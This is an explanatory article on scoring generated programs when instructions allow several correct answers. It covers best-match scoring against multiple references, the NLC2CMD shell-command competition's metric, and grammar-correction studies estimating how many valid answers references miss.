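# Scoring programs when an instruction allows several correct ones: multiple references, best-match scoring and interpretation mismatch

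## Instructions with several correct programs, and how programs are scored

A code-generation benchmark is a set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well language models write programs. Each task has an instruction that tells the model in plain language what program to write. The model writes a program, and a scoring procedure gives it a score, often just pass or fail. Most procedures use either a reference, which is an answer that the benchmark's authors wrote or approved, or tests that the authors derived from a reference.

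This works well when the instruction has a single meaning, but many instructions have more than one. Someone who asks for a program to "remove the duplicates" from [3, 1, 3, 2] may want [3, 1, 2], which keeps the first copy of each number. They may also want [1, 2, 3], which lists the distinct numbers in order of size, or [1, 2], which leaves out any number that occurred twice. Each result follows from a different interpretation, a reasonable meaning of the instruction that determines what a correct program must do. The programmer has to decide what counts as a duplicate and how to order the result. These are open choices, decisions that change the program's result and that the instruction leaves to the programmer. An instruction with at least one open choice is underspecified.

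*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines an instruction as ambiguous for code generation if it has two plausible interpretations, I and I′, and F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x) for at least one input x, where F_I(x) is the output that I requires. If two interpretations always require the same output, the ambiguity is harmless. The definition concerns ambiguity in the task itself, which *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes from an unclear input to a clear task, such as a sentence whose pronoun could refer to two people.

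### Which differences remain when the code runs

Here are five programs that a model might write for the duplicates instruction, with their results on two inputs.

| What the program does | Result for [3, 1, 3, 2] | Result for [1, 2, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Goes through the list and keeps a number if it has not appeared before | [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| Stores the numbers as keys of a Python dictionary, then lists the keys | [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2] |
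| Sorts the distinct numbers | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2] |
| Keeps only the numbers that occur once | [1, 2] | [1] |
| Drops a number only if it equals the one just before it | [3, 1, 3, 2] | [1, 2] |

The loop and the dictionary have little code in common, but they behave the same way when run.

The loop, the sort and the program that keeps single occurrences behave differently, and the instruction allows all three equally. Running them shows the difference but gives no reason to prefer one result.

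The program that looks only at the neighbouring number also behaves differently, but the instruction to remove duplicates rules it out, because it leaves two 3s in [3, 1, 3, 2]. If the instruction also included "keep the first copy of each number and leave the order alone", the program that sorts the list would be wrong too.

The right-hand column of the table shows that four of the five programs, including the incorrect one, return the same list on [1, 2, 2]. Programs that agree on a few inputs can therefore still behave differently on others.

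### Five ways to score a program

Suppose the benchmark's authors had the first-copy interpretation in mind and the model wrote the sort. Whether the sort counts as correct depends on the scoring method.

**Comparing text.** Some measures compare the program's text with the reference without running either. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts shared word sequences, and CodeBLEU adds comparisons of syntax and data flow. The sort and the dictionary program would both receive middling scores that depend on their wording, although the dictionary program is correct even under the authors' own interpretation. Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, show the problem with three functions that check for palindromes. Two are almost identical in text (surface similarity 0.99), but one changed comparison operator gives them a functional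 similarity of 0. Another pair looks quite different (0.48) but behaves identically. When they tested CodeBLEU and three similar measures on pairs of equivalent programs, all four scores rose and fell with surface similarity. A survey, *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence* (2026), calls BLEU and CodeBLEU increasingly marginal in code-generation research, though Dristi and Dwyer found 93 works from 2021 to 2025 that used CodeBLEU in their evaluation. Some benchmarks, such as *DevBench* (2026), still report text similarity alongside tests and a judge model.

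**Comparing results after execution.** The scorer runs the model's program and the reference on the same inputs and compares the outputs. The dictionary program now gets full marks. The sort does not, because [1, 2, 3] differs from [3, 1, 2]. If the score is the share of matching outputs, the sort gets partial credit from the inputs on which the two interpretations agree. The amount depends more on the choice of inputs than on the quality of the program. Dristi and Dwyer's benchmark scores programs this way, with 1,000 to 2,000 generated inputs per pair.

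**Running tests.** A test specifies an input and a condition on the output, usually that it equals a given value. The common summary is pass@k, an estimate of the probability that at least one of k attempts passes every test. If c of n generated programs pass, then pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For k = 1 this is c/n. A program that correctly implements a valid but unexpected interpretation fails if any test checks a point where that interpretation differs from the one used to write the tests. Otherwise it passes. The sort would pass a suite that contained only [1, 2, 2]. Raising k helps only if the model's interpretation varies between attempts.

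**Running a checker.** A checker, or special judge, is a small program that reads the input and the output and accepts any output that meets a condition. Programming contests need checkers because their problems often openly allow several answers. *AutoCode* (2025) lists the usual cases: a problem that asks for any valid path through a graph, decimal results that may differ within a tolerance, and flexible formats such as "Yes" or "YES". *CodeElo* (2025) drew 100 contest problems at random and found that 30 required a checker. Listing every correct answer instead is often impractical. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ordering n items so that each comes after those it depends on, which can have up to n! valid orders, or 3,628,800 for ten items.

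Without checkers, tests can reject correct programs. Wang and colleagues ran human submissions with known verdicts through the tests of CodeContests, a large and widely used problem collection. For over 4,000 of the 10,166 problems they examined, the tests rejected at least nine in ten of the correct submissions. Missing checkers were one of two main causes. The other was test inputs that broke the problems' rules, so the figure does not measure the effect of missing checkers alone. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) avoided the need for checkers by excluding every problem that required a special judge.

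For the duplicates task, a checker might require each distinct number exactly once, in any order. It would accept the sorted output but still reject [1, 2], so a checker covers only the open choices its author noticed. It can also accept too much, since a program that sorted some lists and left others in their original order would pass.

**Asking a judge model.** A second language model can read the instruction and the program and judge whether the program is correct. *From Code to Courtroom* (2025), a survey of this practice, notes that it requires neither execution nor a reference. The judge could therefore in principle accept a program that follows an unexpected interpretation, but it may also add requirements of its own. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models over 700 tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short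 Python tasks, GPT-4o (2024) rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it had to answer only yes or no, and 73.2% when it also had to explain and repair the faults it found. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) rejected 26.2% and 36.0%. Of the 4,190 explanations for rejecting a correct program, 14.1% relied on a requirement that the instruction did not contain. However, the study treats the benchmark's own solution as correct by definition, so some of these rejections may come from a judge that read an unclear instruction in another reasonable way.

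### Best-match scoring, and what a failure can mean

If several programs are correct, a benchmark can store several references. Best-match scoring compares the answer with each of them and keeps the highest result:

score(y) = max over r ∈ R of s(y, r)

Here y is the model's answer, R is the set of references, and s(y, r) is the score y gets when r is the only reference. The function s may measure how similar the texts are or how well their outputs agree. A reference r may also be a set of tests written for one interpretation, in which case s is 1 if y passes them all. The maximum is taken over references, whereas pass@k with k above 1 gives the model credit for the best of several attempts.

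Let s be 1 if two programs return the same list for [3, 1, 3, 2] and 0 otherwise. With the loop as the only reference, the sort scores 0. Adding a sorting reference raises its score to 1, but the program that keeps single occurrences still scores 0 until someone thinks of that interpretation and adds a reference for it. The neighbour program scores 0 against all three. Adding a reference can never lower a score, which matters when comparing results, as in the shell-command competition NLC2CMD. How many valid answers still fail depends on coverage, the probability that a valid answer, drawn according to how often people would give it, is among the references.

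Scoring can mark a valid answer wrong, which is a false rejection, or an invalid answer right, which is a false acceptance. One badly chosen test can produce both errors. If the only test expects [1, 2] for the input [1, 2, 2], the neighbour program passes, which is a false acceptance, and the program that keeps single occurrences fails, which is a false rejection.

A recorded failure can likewise have two different causes. If the benchmark scores the first-copy interpretation on [3, 1, 3, 2], the sort fails through interpretation mismatch, because the model followed a reasonable interpretation other than the one the benchmark scores. The neighbour program fails through model error, because it is wrong under every reasonable interpretation. Both appear in the results as 0. Telling them apart requires either a written list of the other interpretations or a person who reads the program, and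 in both cases somebody has to decide what is reasonable, which no formula can settle. For example, a reader who thinks that "remove the duplicates" could never mean [1, 2] will count that answer as a model error.

### Evidence from programming exercises

Pawagi and Kumar (2024), in *Probeable Problems for Beginner-level Programming-with-AI Contests*, took up Schneider's 1978 proposal to leave some assignments incomplete on purpose so that students learn to notice the gaps. They wrote six exercises with four kinds of omission: the definition of a term, the behaviour on certain inputs, the type of the result, and the rule for breaking ties. The duplicates instruction has all four, since it leaves open what counts as a duplicate, what to do with an empty list, whether the result is a list or a set, and which of the two 3s should stay. In an exercise that asked for the index of the smallest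 positive integer, the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot filled in the missing details without pointing them out and wrote a program that differed from the intended one.

Denny, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Unknown*, used three such exercises in a course with 1,028 students, who could submit inputs and see the expected outputs before writing code. They counted five questions raised by the request for "the smallest even value" in an array, including whether to return the value or its position and what to do if no number is even. "Find the first vowel" is also ambiguous. For "pear" the teachers wanted "a", the first vowel in the alphabet, but most people would probably say "e". Fewer than 2% of 2,896 attempts went straight to a correct program without trying any input beyond the sample provided, and the researchers doubted that even those were honest.

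Nandan and Kumar (2025), in *Ambiguity Resolution with Human Feedback for Code Writing Tasks*, counted the reasonable interpretations of six short exercises and found between 2 and 16 for each. The three exercises taken from a course all had 16. They also had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 2024 model, revise its programs after a person supplied the desired outputs for selected inputs. When the instruction was "count the number of digits in n" and the person wanted only distinct digits counted, the model still counted every digit in all 25 runs.

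These exercises are deliberately ambiguous, so the counts show how much a short sentence can leave open, not how often people write such sentences. *StudentEval* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to ordinary use. It collects 1,749 instructions for 48 problems from 80 students who had completed one programming course. The students saw a function's name, its parameters and some examples of input and output, described the function in their own words, and learned at once whether a model's program passed the tests. They were trying to be clear, but their failed instructions often had familiar gaps, such as whether the function should print its result or return it.

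Successful instructions could still have gaps. The researchers generated programs repeatedly from each instruction with StarCoderBase, a 2023 model, and counted two programs as distinct if their outputs differed on at least one test input. Instructions that succeeded on a student's first attempt produced 1.9 distinct functions on average, and those that succeeded on a later, final attempt produced 2.2. One successful instruction, about capitalising every other letter of each word, produced seven. These counts are lower bounds, because programs that agree on three or four test inputs may differ on others.

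They are not counts of interpretations, though. The capitalisation instruction leaves open whether the letters in between should become lower case, but a weak model could also have produced several of the seven by mistake. Yang and colleagues rewrote clear instructions to make them ambiguous and measured how often two programs from the same model had different test results. For GPT-4, released in 2023, the rate on HumanEval tasks rose from 14.09% to 28.29%, so about half of the disagreement was already present when the instructions were clear.

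## Shell commands scored against their closest reference: the NLC2CMD competition

In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted NLC2CMD, a competition in translating plain English into shell commands. A shell is a program for controlling a computer by typing commands, and Bash is the most popular one on Linux. A command starts with a utility, a small program such as `ls`. The command may also include flags, which change what the utility does, and arguments, such as file names. In `ls -R photos`, the utility `ls` lists files, the flag `-R` extends the list to all subfolders, and the argument `photos` names the folder. A vertical bar, or pipe, sends the output of one utility to the next.

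Several shell commands can often carry out the same request. In *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition*, Agarwal, Chakraborti and colleagues (2021) give the example of listing every file in a folder and its subfolders, which `tree`, `ls -R` and `find` can all do. The organisers therefore compared each predicted command with all the references for its request and kept the best score. The competition is an early example of best-match scoring for programs.

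### Where the references came from

The final test set had 1,867 items. A thousand came from the collection presented in *NL2Bash* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2018). Ten freelancers who knew shell scripting looked for commands in forums, tutorials and course materials, and paired each command with a one-sentence description. Because they started from the commands, few descriptions have more than one command. The 9,305 pairs left after cleaning contain 8,559 different descriptions, so at most 9% have a second command, although one has nine.

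Most of the other 867 items came from the query log of Tellina, a public web tool for the same task. The organisers took nearly 1,000 requests that people had typed into the tool, and three programmers with Bash experience wrote commands for them, from memory or with the help of manuals and web searches. Most requests received several references, presumably because programmers often choose different commands for the same request. About 700 requests were left after filtering. Nearly 100 further items came from volunteers who submitted pairs through the competition's website.

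Keeping the best match was already common in text generation. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) describes two measures that take a maximum. METEOR compares a sentence with each human reference separately and keeps the best match. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the output and a reference share, then takes the highest precision (the share of the output that this sequence covers) and the highest recall (the share of the reference) over all references.

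Those two maxima can come from different references. Suppose the output has four words. One reference contains all four among its eight words, which gives precision 1 and recall 0.5. A second reference has only two words, both in the output, which gives precision 0.5 and recall 1. With equal weight on precision and recall, the output scores 0.67 against either reference, but ROUGE-L combines the two maxima into a perfect 1. NLC2CMD followed METEOR's rule, which avoids this problem. Alongside grades from human judges, Lin and colleagues had also reported a maximum for commands, the largest overlap in utilities, flags and reserved symbols between a system's command and any reference.

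### How the metric works

The NLC2CMD metric ignores arguments and looks only at utilities and flags. For a single utility, let P be the set of flags in the model's command and Q the set in the reference. The flag score is

F = (2·|P ∩ Q| − |P ∪ Q|) / max(|P|, |Q|)

where |P ∩ Q| is the number of flags that both commands have and |P ∪ Q| the number that at least one of them has. Identical sets give 1, and every surplus or missing flag lowers the score. If neither command has flags, the formula divides zero by zero, but one of the organisers' worked examples shows that this case counts as a full match.

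The metric then goes through the two commands position by position. Where the utilities are the same, the position is worth (1 + F)/2, and where they differ it is worth −1. If vᵢ is the value of position i, T the number of utilities in the longer command, and δ the confidence between 0 and 1 that the system attached to its answer, the score against one reference is

s(y, r) = (δ/T) · (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T)

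and the score of the command is the maximum of s(y, r) over all references r.

A system could offer up to five commands for each request, so the scoring involved a second maximum. If at least one command had a positive score, the system received the highest score. Otherwise, it received the average. The organisers at first took the maximum in every case, but changed this when it turned out that a system could avoid ever scoring below zero on an item by adding a last command with confidence 0, which always scores 0.

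The organisers illustrate the flag score with the reference `find / -name linux` and the answer `find / -EXdsx -name linux`, which adds five unwanted flags. The commands share one flag and have six different flags between them, and the larger of their two flag sets has six. The flag score F is therefore (2 − 6)/6 = −0.667, and the command scores (1 − 0.667)/2, which the organisers print as 0.1666. An answer with the wrong utility scores much lower. For example, `touch` in place of `mkdir` scores −1.

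This penalty is severe when the other utility is also correct. Suppose the request is to list all files in a folder and its subfolders, the only reference is `tree`, and the model answers `ls -R` with full confidence. The utilities differ, so a correct answer receives −1, the lowest possible score. If `ls -R` is also a reference, comparing the answer with it gives F = (2 − 1)/1 = 1 and a score of 1. The answer keeps the higher of the two scores, so adding this reference raises its score from −1 to 1, the highest possible.

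Something similar could happen to the winning system. One request was to find all empty files below the current directory and delete them. The reference, `find . -type f -empty -print0 | xargs -0 /bin/rm`, passes the files to a second utility for deletion. The system's first answer, `find Path -type f -empty -delete`, where `Path` stands for the folder, does the job with `find` alone. Against that reference, the answer scores 0.5 for the first position and −1 for the missing second utility, which averages −0.25 (or −0.5 if `rm` counts as a third utility). The score could be positive only if there were another reference or if one of the system's other four commands matched better.

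### Why the organisers did not run the commands

Agarwal and colleagues considered running the commands in a controlled environment and comparing the results, which would credit correct commands whatever utilities and flags they use. Comparing the commands without running them cannot do this reliably, because Bash can express any computation, and no procedure can decide for every pair of programs in such a language whether they do the same thing.

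But running commands has its own problems. The environment must be isolated and start in the same state each time, and side effects are hard to measure. Two different commands can also have the same result by accident. If a folder holds only text files, a command that deletes everything and one that deletes only text files both leave it empty. Testing in several environments makes this less likely. The organisers decided against running commands mainly because they were still collecting test items during the competition, and because a command without its arguments does not specify which files to work on.

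In *NL2CMD*, a follow-up by the winning team, Fu, Teng and colleagues (2023) also judged it impractical to build environments for some 10,000 different situations. When they put standard values into the NL2Bash commands and ran them on a virtual machine, only 22.8% finished without an error within half a second. They note that a command may fail only because the machine lacks the files it needs. Scoring by execution would require setting up suitable files for most of the items.

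Even then, comparing outputs directly would have failed on the file-listing example. `tree` draws a diagram, `ls -R` groups the names by folder, and `find` prints one path per line. `find` also includes hidden files, which the other two omit unless given a flag. The request for "all the files" does not specify whether to include hidden ones, so the three commands, which the organisers offer as equivalent, match two different interpretations.

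### Results and errors

The winning team, Magnum from Vanderbilt University, scored 0.532 by combining five translation models. The next three teams scored 0.513, 0.499 and 0.489. Tellina, which the organisers had not retrained for the new metric, scored 0.138. One team used a much simpler method, which looked up the most similar requests in the training data and returned their commands. It scored 0.361 in its plainest form and 0.472 after several improvements.

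The winning result, which Fu and colleagues call 53.2% accuracy, is an average score on a scale from −1 to 1, not the share of correct commands. A system that scored 1 on 76.6% of the items and −1 on the rest would have the same average. The score is also for the best of five answers. The metric ignores arguments, so it treats `find . -type f`, which lists files, and `find . -type d`, which lists folders, as the same command.

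Several teams adapted to being scored on the best of their five answers. The team with the retrieval method gained about 0.01 by removing duplicate commands, which wasted places among the five. It gained another 0.043 by lowering its stated confidence on difficult requests, which reduces the penalty when every answer is wrong. The runner-up, Hubris, generated a larger pool of commands, chose the five whose wording differed most, and gave each a confidence of 1. As long as one of the five scores well, the other four don't affect the result.

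Five varied suggestions may well be useful to someone who can read Bash and picks from a list, and they can cover several interpretations of an unclear request. But the score is too high if the user just runs the first suggestion. Agarwal and colleagues discuss alternatives such as the mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 if the first answer is right, 1/2 if the second is the first right one, and so on. They also suggest a larger penalty for wrong commands that change the state of the machine. Under the competition's rule, a suggestion that deletes the wrong folder doesn't lower the score if the list also contains a better one.

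Fu and colleagues analysed the winning system's errors on the 1,867 items and found that more than two thirds involved the wrong utility. The system most often confused `ls` and `grep`, which searches for text, with `find`. They attributed this to the overlap between the three utilities, which are all very common. Training data probably contributed, since 63% of the NL2Bash commands begin with `find`. But if two utilities overlap, some of the recorded errors may be correct commands that no annotator had written down. The error count does not distinguish these from real mistakes, because it relies on the same references as the score.

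The organisers' sample of outputs also contains a likely interpretation mismatch. For "list the users on the system", the reference command prints the file in which Linux keeps its user accounts. Two of the top three teams' systems answered with `who`, which shows the people currently logged in. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failure to missing knowledge of that file. However, "users on the system" can easily mean the people using it now, and in that case `who` is the right utility to start from. The three programmers could have added a reference for this second meaning, but the procedure did not require them to look for other meanings.

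Fu and colleagues later reported a score of 80.6% for ChatGPT on NL2Bash, without training it for the task. They took its consistent scores of 80% or more on the dataset's training, validation and test portions as evidence that it had not seen the answers in its own training data. This evidence is weak, because the commands all came from public web pages and ChatGPT could have seen all three portions equally.

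### What the maximum does to a score

Adding a reference can raise a best-match score but never lower it, so an unchanged system can appear to improve when a benchmark gains references between editions. The ranking of systems can change too. With `tree` as the only reference, a system that answers `tree` beats one that answers `ls -R` by 2 points. Once `ls -R` is also a reference, the two systems tie.

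Items with more references are also easier, other things being equal. A difference between a system's scores on the Tellina requests and on the NL2Bash descriptions could therefore come from either the kind of request or the number of references. The same ambiguity affects a recent benchmark outside programming. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) introduces 283 graduate-level science problems with images. It compares each step of a model's reasoning with expert solutions and reports the best score over them. Of the 94 physics problems, 30 have a second solution, but only one of the 30 mathematics problems does. A model that reasons equally well in both subjects could score higher in physics just because of the extra solutions. Scoring every item against the same number of references, drawn at random where there are more, would remove this advantage but would also reject more valid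 answers.

Under this rule, a faulty reference lets a wrong answer pass even if the other references are correct, because a single match is enough. Lin and colleagues asked two freelancers to check 100 of their pairs, and the freelancers found errors in 15. One command was described as listing all executables in a directory but also listed folders, which usually have the same permission. If such a command is the only reference, correct answers fail too. Adding correct references fixes that, but the faulty command still passes. If each reference independently has a 15% chance of being faulty, an item with three references has a 39% chance (1 − 0.85³) of containing at least one faulty reference. The risk for NLC2CMD was probably smaller, since four of the 15 errors were typing mistakes in arguments, which its metric ignores.

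Wrong answers can also match a good reference by accident. If each of n independent references had a 5% chance of an accidental match, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 9.8% for two references and 18.5% for four. References that resemble each other add less, and four near-copies would leave the chance close to 5%. The second maximum, taken over the submitted answers, raises the chance further. Five wrong answers and four references make 20 comparisons, and if all were independent, the chance of at least one accidental match would be 64%.

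This risk depends on s, the comparison inside the maximum. If s requires the whole command to be identical, wrong answers rarely match by accident, so extra references add little risk. If s ignores arguments, or checks the output in only one small folder, each extra reference gives a wrong answer another chance to match. When each reference is a set of tests, as in the MBUPP benchmark for Python functions, the risk depends on how thorough the tests are.

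### The maximum compared with the average

A scorer could instead average over the references. The table applies both rules to the file-listing request, with every answer given full confidence. `ls -R` is correct, but `ls` alone is wrong because it lists only the top folder.

| References | `ls -R`, maximum | `ls -R`, average | `ls`, maximum | `ls`, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tree` | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
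| `tree`, `ls -R` | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| `tree`, `ls -R`, `find` | 1 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.67 |
| the same three and a faulty `ls` | 1 | −0.25 | 1 | −0.25 |

Averaging lowers the correct answer's score when the annotators add `find`, even though `find` is a good reference. No single command can resemble all three references, so a more complete list of alternatives makes a high score impossible. Taking the maximum avoids this problem, but neither rule handles the faulty reference in the last row, which gives the right and wrong answers equal scores.

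Averaging makes more sense when the references are several attempts at the same thing, with incidental differences in wording. CIDEr, an image-caption measure that Dušek and colleagues also describe, averages the similarity to all references, so an unusual phrase in one caption has little influence.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both ideas on judge models in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They gave 11 open models pairs of answers to general instructions, along with reference answers from stronger models, and measured how often the judges preferred the same answer as people did. When the prompt asked for the best match with any one of three references, agreement averaged 74.8% over four datasets. When it asked for overall similarity to all three, agreement was 76.2%. A prompt with only one reference did slightly better than either, at 77.0%. The highest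 agreement, 78.9%, came from a different prompt, with the judge deciding separately for each reference and the final choice made by majority vote.

This is limited evidence against taking the maximum score. The judges were told to look for the best match, but nobody scored the answer against each reference and took the highest score. The prompts also differed in other ways. The best-match prompt was slightly ahead of the overall-similarity prompt on two of the four datasets and behind by more than three points on the other two. The references were model answers to the same instruction, so nobody had selected them to represent different interpretations. If they did represent different interpretations, the majority vote would be a poor choice, because an answer that fits one of three interpretations would lose by two votes to one.

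The science benchmark is closer to that situation, because its experts kept a second or third solution only if it took a substantially different route. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* also compares the scores that a chain of reasoning receives against its best-matched and worst-matched solutions, and finds that they can differ substantially. In a problem about two rotating masses, one expert solution calculates the angular momentum of each mass directly and the other uses the inertia tensor, a table of numbers that describes how the mass is distributed. GPT-5.4, paired with an image generator, and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the correct result, but GPT-5.4 came closer to the first solution and Gemini to the second. The gap between best and worst match shows how much a score would depend on which solution the experts happened to write down. It can be measured only for the 72 problems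 with at least two solutions. For the other 211, a low score may mean poor reasoning or a valid route that is missing from the references.

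## How many references would be enough: measurements from grammar correction

Measuring how often the references omit a valid answer requires many independent answers to the same item. Such collections are rare for programs, but researchers have made them for correcting the grammar of sentences written by language learners. The learner's sentence corresponds to the instruction and the corrected sentence to the program, and the usual measures also score each answer against the reference it matches best. Corrections are quick to write, so researchers can collect dozens for one sentence.

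### Fifty corrections of the same sentence

For *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, Choshen and Abend (2018) took 52 sentences of at most 15 words from learners' essays and collected 50 corrections of each from native English-speaking crowd workers. They told the workers to correct only where necessary and not to improve the style. One learner wrote, "Other relatives may have the same possibilities to have such kind of disease." Its 50 corrections, among the most varied in the set, include 44 different versions. Some workers repaired only the ending ("such a disease"), while others replaced "possibilities" with "chance", "risk" or "likelihood".

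Fifty corrections cannot include every valid one, so Choshen and Abend estimated how many were missing. They used UnseenEst, an algorithm from genetics that estimates how many variants a gene has, including unobserved ones. Roughly speaking, if many corrections occur only once in the sample, there must be many more outside it. These are the averages per sentence.

| Corrections that would come from | Number per sentence | Share of all corrections people would write |
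|---|---|---|
| at least 1 person in 10 | 1.35 | 37% |
| at least 1 person in 100 | 8.72 | 58% |
| at least 1 person in 1,000 | 74.34 | 75% |
| anyone | 1,351.24 | 100% |

The last quarter of the probability is spread over nearly 1,300 corrections, each of which would be written by fewer than one person in a thousand. The total is the least certain number in the table, because a sample of 50 contains little information about such rare corrections and the estimate depends heavily on the algorithm. Rare corrections could also be mistakes. Choshen and Abend had three annotators check them, and even the rarest were judged valid 78% of the time. If 22% of the 1,351 are invalid, more than 1,000 valid corrections remain.

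### Coverage and the bias it causes

Let p(y) be the probability that a person would give the valid answer y. The coverage of a set of references is the sum of p(y) over the different answers in it. If M people chosen at random each write one reference, all of them miss y with probability (1 − p(y))^M. The expected coverage is therefore

C_M = Σ p(y) · [1 − (1 − p(y))^M]

With one reference this is Σ p(y)², the chance that two people give the same answer.

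Suppose an instruction has three interpretations, which 60%, 30% and 10% of people would follow. One random reference has an expected coverage of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46%. Two have an expected coverage of 0.6 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 0.19 = 68%, and three have 79%. The gains shrink because new references often repeat old ones. An author who deliberately wrote a reference for each interpretation, starting with the most common, would reach 60%, 90% and 100% with one, two and three references.

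Suppose a system's answers are valid with probability v, and its valid answers are distributed in the same way as people's. If the scorer accepts only answers that match a reference, the expected score is v · C_M, which is too low by v · (1 − C_M). In the example, a system with 80% valid answers would score 36.8% with one reference. A larger test set would make the score more precise but would not reduce the bias, which does not depend on the number of test items.

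Choshen and Abend applied this calculation to their estimated distributions. A perfect system (v = 1) would score only about 0.5 with 20 random references per sentence. One more reference would then add about 0.004, so reaching 0.6 would take at least 25 more. Avoiding duplicates helps somewhat, since ten different references give a little over 0.47.

Most grammar-correction research reports F0.5 instead of exact matches. F0.5 combines precision and recall over edits, giving precision twice the weight. A widely used test set from the CoNLL-2014 competition has two references, and with that number a perfect system would score 0.42.

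### When it pays to leave an error alone

Low coverage can also influence what systems learn to do. Suppose a system suspects that a phrase is wrong. Let d be the probability that the suspicion is right, q the probability that the system can produce a valid correction, and c the probability that the references include that correction. If the system changes nothing, it gets credit when the phrase was fine after all, which has probability 1 − d. If it makes the correction, it gets credit with probability q · c. Leaving the phrase alone is the better policy when

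q · c < 1 − d

With d = 0.8 and q = 0.6, correcting the phrase has an expected score of 0.6 under full coverage, compared with 0.2 for leaving it unchanged. At 30% coverage, the expected score for correcting falls to 0.18, so leaving the phrase unchanged scores better even though it is wrong four times out of five. Precision-weighted measures such as F0.5 favor caution even more. If a rejected correction loses half as much as an accepted one gains, correcting scores better only when coverage exceeds 78%, compared with 33% when there is no penalty.

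Coverage is high for errors with few possible repairs, such as a missing plural ending, and low for a badly chosen verb. By this argument, systems developed against few references will fix plurals but leave badly chosen verbs uncorrected. The CoNLL-2014 systems fit this prediction. They attempted about 96 noun-number corrections for every 100 in the references, but only 15 per 100 for verb choice.

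Choosing a verb is also harder than adding an "s", and Choshen and Abend acknowledge that low coverage may not be the cause. To separate the two explanations, they took one system's 100 best candidates for each sentence and picked the one that scored highest against a given number of references. With more references, the chosen candidates changed more words. The system stayed the same, so this difference came only from the scoring.

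### Dividing by the human score

An earlier proposal was to accept that scores are too low and rescale them. Bryant and Ng (2015), in *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, had ten native speakers correct all 50 essays from CoNLL-2014, which contain 1,312 sentences. At about 45 minutes per essay, the work took about 375 hours in total. Each annotator made between 2,391 and 5,560 edits. For one sentence that Bryant and Ng examine closely, the ten annotators gave ten different corrections, all acceptable.

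Bryant and Ng then scored each person against every combination of the others, taking the best match for each sentence. Even against nine others, people averaged 72.6 out of 100. Bryant and Ng concluded that a system's score should be divided by the human score for the same number of references. The table shows the result for two systems from the competition, CAMB and AMU.

| Annotators used as references | People | CAMB | CAMB ÷ people | AMU | AMU ÷ people |
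|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 61% | 24.2 | 53% |
| 2 | 56.7 | 37.8 | 67% | 33.5 | 59% |
| 5 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 72% | 43.8 | 65% |
| 9 | 72.6 | 53.5 | 74% | 49.3 | 68% |

AMU's ratio rises from 53% to 68% across the rows, although neither AMU's output nor the annotators' corrections changed. Division therefore does not solve the problem, because a shortage of references does not lower every score by the same factor. The difference in points is steadier, at about 22 to 24 in every row.

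Choshen and Abend raise a more fundamental objection: the score a system loses to missing references depends on which errors it tries to correct. Bryant and Ng's own data support this. Their annotators scored nearly 90 against their nine colleagues on noun number or subject–verb agreement alone, but much lower on word choice. A system that fixes only plurals therefore loses little to missing references, and dividing its score by the overall human score makes it look better than it is. Choshen and Abend found two systems that scored higher than a perfect system's 0.42, so the ratio would rate them as better than perfect.

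This last result depends on whose corrections count as perfect, though. With two references, Bryant and Ng's annotators averaged 0.57. They had detailed instructions, and many had a background in teaching or proofreading. Choshen and Abend used crowd workers and reconstructed the individual edits with a heuristic, and either choice could have lowered their figure.

### Matching piece by piece

Some later measures make better use of the same references. *CLEME* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2023) divides a sentence into chunks, with the same boundaries in the answer and all references. One version counts a chunk as correct if it matches the corresponding chunk in any reference. For example, one system changed "ways can" to "ways that can", as in the first reference, and "control or cure" to "control and cure", as in the second. Scoring against either reference alone would mark one of these changes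 wrong, but CLEME can accept both.

This can considerably reduce the number of references needed. A sentence with three errors and two good repairs for each has eight good corrections. Two references are enough to cover all eight if they differ at every error and the repairs do not depend on each other. Three annotators judged between 91% and 94% of chunk pairs to be independent. With a single reference there is nothing to combine, so CLEME works like the older measures.

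It is less clear that combining references improves system rankings. With the ten annotators' references, the sentence-level version that keeps each reference whole correlated more closely with human rankings (0.92) than the version that combines them (0.86). With expert references limited to minimal edits, the combined version correlated slightly better (0.82 against 0.81). In *A Formal Framework for Fluency-based Multi-Reference Evaluation in Grammatical Error Correction*, Klinger, Huang and colleagues (2025) compare four rules for handling several references: the best score, a plain average, a weighted average and merged word-sequence counts. They conclude that the rules capture different aspects of quality.

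Missing references still matter for newer models. Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, examined 1,730 corrections in which a fine-tuned GPT-4o differed from the reference. Two judge models decided the cases on which they agreed, and two people decided the rest. Together they rated GPT-4o's version better than the reference in 35.6% of cases, equally good in 38.2% and worse in 26.2%. Judge models may favour the style of other models, but these judges' verdicts matched those of human experts 82% of the time. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's F0.5 from 0.46 to 0.66 on one of the test sets. Part of that gain may come from learning what annotators tend to write, which F0.5 does not separate from better grammar.

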